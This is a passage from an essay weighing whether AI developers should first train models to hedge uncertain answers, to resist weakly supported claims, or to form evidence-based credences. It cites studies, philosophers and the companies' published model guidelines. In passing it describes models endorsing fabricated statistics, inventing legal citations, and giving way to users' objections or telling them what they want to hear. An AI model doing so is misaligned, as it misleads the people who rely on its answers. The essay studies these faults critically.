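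Research on epistemic vigilance in people suggests that a model should also check things such as a source's motives. *Under the Influence* (2026), a study of vigilance in AI agents, cites the finding that people consider scientific research less credible when they learn it was privately funded.

A vigilant reader also examines the claim itself. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested six models on conflicting sources, one of which supported its claim with fabricated statistics, such as an impossibly narrow margin of error. The models reliably spotted the fabrication in isolation, but treated the statistics as valid when they had to combine the sources into one answer. They sometimes endorsed the source even after noting the problem in their reasoning. Having a model check each source separately before combining them might therefore help, if the final answer takes the results into account.

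## Arguments for putting hedging or resistance first

A developer with limited time has to decide which remedy to work on first, and the right choice depends partly on where a model's false answers come from. Some are the model's own mistakes, such as a wrong fact it learned in training, and it adopts others from a user, a web page or another model.

Suppose that good hedging halves the number of people who believe a false answer, whatever its origin. Suppose also that good resistance stops three quarters of adopted falsehoods and does nothing about the model's own mistakes. (These numbers are invented.) Then

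false beliefs prevented by hedging = 50%

false beliefs prevented by resistance = 75% × share of false answers that the model adopted

Resistance prevents more than hedging only if the model adopted over two thirds of its false answers. A chatbot that answers trivia questions from memory is probably below that threshold, while an agent that reads many web pages could be above it. But the calculation assumes that both remedies work and that neither affects the other, both of which are open to dispute.

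### Hedging first

The argument for starting with hedging has three premises:

1. A model's answers reach many readers who can't check them, or don't.
2. Those readers take a plain assertion as a sign that the model knows.
3. A model can identify many of its doubtful answers, so it can hedge those and state the rest plainly.

People often don't check a chatbot's claims even when they can. This weakens one objection to the first premise, that checking is easier than ever because many chatbots link to their sources. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented, although lawyers routinely look up cases. A model's reach also matters, even if most readers are careful. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, points out that Claude talks to a great many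 people at once. If it nudged them all towards its own views, the effect on society could be far larger than if one person did the same.

The second premise would fail if readers learned to discount a chatbot's tone. In an experiment by Li and Steyvers, people learned to correct for an overconfident AI, but they had feedback that chatbot users rarely get. Rathi and colleagues found that people relied on plain assertions even more than on boosted ones, so this premise holds up well.

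The third premise is the most doubtful. In the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, hedges based on GPT-4.1's own uncertainty worked no better than having no hedges, and they seemed to discourage people from making some correct moves. A defender can reply that the best models of 2026 are much better at rating their confidence, at least when asked for a number. The premise may therefore be true of some models on some subjects, and before training a model to hedge, a developer would need to test how well its confidence distinguishes its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

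### Resistance first

The argument for starting with resistance also has three premises:

1. A hedge on an adopted falsehood still spreads it.
2. Adopted falsehoods do extra harm, because people mistake the model's agreement for independent confirmation.
3. A model can learn to resist weakly supported claims without rejecting well-supported ones.

The obvious objection to the first premise is that hedges work. In the trivia experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people rarely relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's". But those people saw the hedge themselves, and it may be lost when a reader repeats the answer or another model summarises it. OpenAI (2025) also treated hedged errors as harmful, ranking a hedged wrong answer below no answer in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave.

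When a user supplies a falsehood, a model's agreement can turn a weak hunch into near certainty. False web pages can also mislead everyone whose question leads a model to them. The second premise therefore can't be dismissed on the grounds that users who supply falsehoods already believe them.

The trade-off between resistance and openness to correction is a problem for the third premise. Claude Opus 5 rarely followed users' suggestions, but it also rejected most suggestions from credible sources. The best reply is that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues made a model better at both resisting and accepting correction by training it on a balanced mix of cases. Even so, resistance protects whatever answer a model starts with. If a model has learned that Sydney is Australia's capital and resists too strongly, it will keep stating the mistake plainly to users who know better. Putting resistance first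 is therefore safest on subjects where the model is mostly right.

### Credence first

On a third view, hedging and resistance both depend on how a model forms its credences:

1. To hedge well, a model needs higher credences in true claims than in false ones.
2. To resist well, it needs credences that respond to evidence and not to tone.
3. Forming credences from evidence is a single ability, so developers who improve it will improve hedging and resistance together.

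The experiment by Kim and colleagues is evidence against the first premise, because randomly placed hedges made people's answers more accurate. But the hedges probably worked by sending people to the linked sources, and users who saw enough hedges might learn to ignore them. People can also use hedges based on a good credence to decide which answers to check.

The second premise is too strong, because tone can be evidence. In the lineup experiment that Wixted and Mickes reanalysed, confident identifications were much more reliable than hesitant ones. A better version would give tone as much weight as the speaker's record justifies, which is very little for an anonymous user.

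Kumaran and colleagues provide the best reason to doubt the third premise. Before testing how Gemma 3 12B responded to advice, they calibrated its confidence in its first answers. They did this by dividing its log-odds by 3.3, which lowered a raw confidence of 99% to 80%. The adjusted figures were fairly good, with a calibration error of 9 percentage points and a discrimination of 88%, but opposing advice still moved the model much further than it should have. A model's confidence can therefore be a useful guide to which of its own answers are right, even if the model gives the wrong weight to somebody else's claim.

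A developer would have to train and test these two separately, even though a defender could call them parts of one ability. That requirement removes much of the practical appeal of the third position. The developer would also have to make sure the credence reached the reader, since the confidence a model states can be far higher than its token probabilities.

### Does training one change the other?

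Better calibration could make a model easier to sway. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on a set of two-option questions, and a user who is right 80% of the time disagrees with one of its answers. The table shows how a perfect Bayesian would respond from two starting points.

| Model's confidence before the objection | Odds after the objection | Confidence afterwards | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
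| 99% (overconfident) | 99 × (0.20 ÷ 0.80) = 24.8 | 96% | Keeps its answer |
| 70% (calibrated) | 2.33 × (0.20 ÷ 0.80) = 0.58 | 37% | Switches |

The calibrated model rightly gives way, because the user is more reliable. If the user were right only 60% of the time, the calibrated model's confidence would fall to 61% and it would keep its answer. Calibration should therefore make a sensible model yield more often on questions where it is unsure, while an overconfident model can look resistant only because it overestimates its own accuracy.

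Some evidence fits this. Yao and colleagues found that models favoured their own answers more strongly after training as assistants, and changed fewer of them when a question included a suggestion. But the same models gave way easily when users objected to their answers, so strong initial preferences didn't protect them from every kind of pressure.

There is little direct evidence on whether hedging or resistance should come first. Kumaran and colleagues rescaled Gemma's confidence afterwards instead of training it to be calibrated, and rescaling can't change which of two answers a model prefers. The experiments on training models to hedge mostly measured calibration, faithfulness and accuracy when nobody disputed the answer. The experiments on resistance mostly counted the answers that models kept or changed, which can't show whether the models also became overconfident. A better test would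 be to train copies of one model to hedge, to resist or to do both, then measure each copy's calibration and its response to good and bad claims.

### When a model may state a claim plainly

Philosophers disagree about when a speaker may assert something without hedging. Timothy Williamson argues that people should assert only what they know. Suppose a friend has one ticket in a million-ticket lottery. Before anyone has heard the result, it seems wrong to tell the friend flatly that the ticket has lost, even though it almost certainly has. If the same standard applied to chatbots, high probability alone would never justify an unhedged assertion.

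Matt Weiner defends a weaker rule, that an assertion should be true. Jennifer Lackey argues that speakers should assert only what is reasonable for them to believe, even if they don't believe it. She imagines a teacher who rejects evolution for religious reasons but teaches it because the evidence supports it, and she considers the teacher's assertions proper. Lackey's rule may suit chatbots best, because it depends on whether the evidence supports a model's answer rather than on what the model believes.

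A related dispute is about when listeners may believe what they are told. Tyler Burge argues that people are entitled to accept what others tell them unless they have a reason to doubt it. Philosophers who follow David Hume think listeners need evidence that the speaker is reliable. If Burge's view extends to chatbots, readers are entitled to believe an unhedged answer, so a model should hedge when it is unsure. On Hume's view readers bear more of the responsibility, but someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject has little evidence of its record there, so hedging helps them too.

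The companies that build chatbots have their own rules. OpenAI's 2025 edition ranked outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. When a model should hedge depends on how far apart these outcomes are. Suppose they are worth 2, 1, 0, −1 and −3 points. For an answer with a probability p of being right, the average scores are

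plain answer: 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

hedged answer: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

The model should then give no answer when p is below 50%, hedge between 50% and 67%, and answer plainly above that. If the penalty for a confident error is 10 points instead of 3, the threshold for a plain answer rises to 90%. OpenAI told its models to hedge more when an error would do more damage, so they should be more cautious about a drug dose than about an actor's name. It also told them to use phrases like "I think" and to avoid percentages unless someone asked for them. Such phrases sound more natural in conversation, but readers vary widely in how they interpret them.

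OpenAI has since revised the Spec, and the October 2026 edition is organised around five values, including honesty and transparency, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says that value means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that models also shouldn't tell people what they seem to want to hear. They can take a side when asked, but should otherwise approach questions objectively. An earlier update in August clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

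Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 edition with an earlier one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He criticised many of the new examples because their answers are too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. He also quoted a passage against two opposite faults: seeking a user's immediate approval and privately deciding what the user "really" wants. According to the passage, the model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, which is a reason to tell people when they seem to be mistaken.

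Anthropic's constitution comes closest to the third position. It asks Claude to base its uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning, even when this conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Claude may sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, so the standard for plain assertion is belief rather than knowledge. The constitution also condemns "epistemic cowardice", meaning deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy or placate people. A hedge can therefore be dishonest if the model has no real doubt.

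Anthropic also argues that Claude should be honest because it has so many conversations that a lie which seemed harmless in one could damage people's trust in all the others. This bears on the worry that a chatbot loses nothing by being wrong, but a confident error can damage trust only if somebody notices it.

These documents describe what the companies want, and their models can fall short of it. Constantin reports that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. In OpenAI's tests, later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance with the Spec. Those scores cover many kinds of behaviour, so they don't separately measure how well the models hedge or resist false claims.

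### Four cases

The table shows what a model might say if its developer had concentrated on one of the three approaches. In the second case, the resignation happened after the model's training data ended.

| Claim | Hedging first | Resistance first | Credence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user says, "I get dizzy when I stand up. It's definitely low blood sugar." | "It might be low blood sugar, but I'm not sure." | "What you've told me doesn't show that it's low blood sugar." | "Dizziness on standing is more typical of a drop in blood pressure. Does it also happen when you're sitting?" |
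| A user says, "The prime minister resigned last week." | "That may be right. My information could be out of date." | "I have no evidence of a resignation, so I won't assume there was one." | "That's quite possible, and it's too recent for me to know about. I'll search for it." |
| A user says, "Raising the minimum wage definitely destroys jobs." | "It may destroy some jobs, but I'm not certain." | "The evidence doesn't justify being that sure." | "Economists disagree. Many studies of modest rises find small effects, but others find job losses." |
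| A web page says that turmeric reverses arthritis and gives no evidence. | "Turmeric may reverse arthritis." | "One page claims this without evidence, so I haven't relied on it." | "Turmeric probably doesn't reverse arthritis. One page says it does, but gives no evidence." |

The user with dizziness makes one claim about the symptom and another about its cause. The model should accept the first, however tentatively the user puts it, because the user knows best whether they feel dizzy. The user has no such advantage about the cause. OpenAI's 2025 edition included a similar case, in which someone asks why they get dizzy on standing up. The approved reply says that dizziness has many possible causes, describes the typical one and explains when to see a doctor. OpenAI rejected a reply that told the user, without hedging, that they had orthostatic hypotension (a drop in blood pressure on standing),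 even though that diagnosis was probably right.

The resignation is the hardest case for a model trained mainly to resist. Its training data would contain no report of the event whether or not it had happened, so the missing report isn't evidence against the user. How far to believe the user depends on how plausible the event was beforehand. If the chance of a recent resignation was 5%, and users are 100 times as likely to report a resignation if it happened as if it didn't, the probability rises to 84%. If the user had said that Australia had just moved its capital to Sydney, the same ratio would raise the probability from 1 in 100,000 to only 0.1%. A search would help in both cases. OpenAI's 2025 edition recommended one even for the population of Paraguay, because a figure from memory was probably out of date.

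When a model hedges on the minimum wage, "economists disagree" gives the user something about the subject to look into, while "I'm not certain" describes the model's own doubt. The 2025 edition asked models to cover the significant views in proportion to how widely accepted and well supported they are. It also said that the factual part of an answer shouldn't change with the user's phrasing, so a user who said "definitely" should get the same facts as one who said "maybe".

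Anthropic wants Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason, but by default to keep its opinions on contested political topics to itself. Those two rules could conflict on the minimum wage, which is both an economic and a political question. Claude could follow both by saying how likely job losses from an increase are without saying whether the government should raise the wage.

The turmeric page shows how hedging can fail. "Turmeric may reverse arthritis" is cautious, but it passes on a claim that the model had no good reason to repeat, and the next summary may drop the "may". Resistance works better here, as long as the model doesn't demand evidence from every page. If it did, it would also reject a railway company's timetable, which offers no evidence that a train leaves at 9:15, even though the company is in a position to know. The model therefore has to consider who is making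 the claim and how they could have found out.
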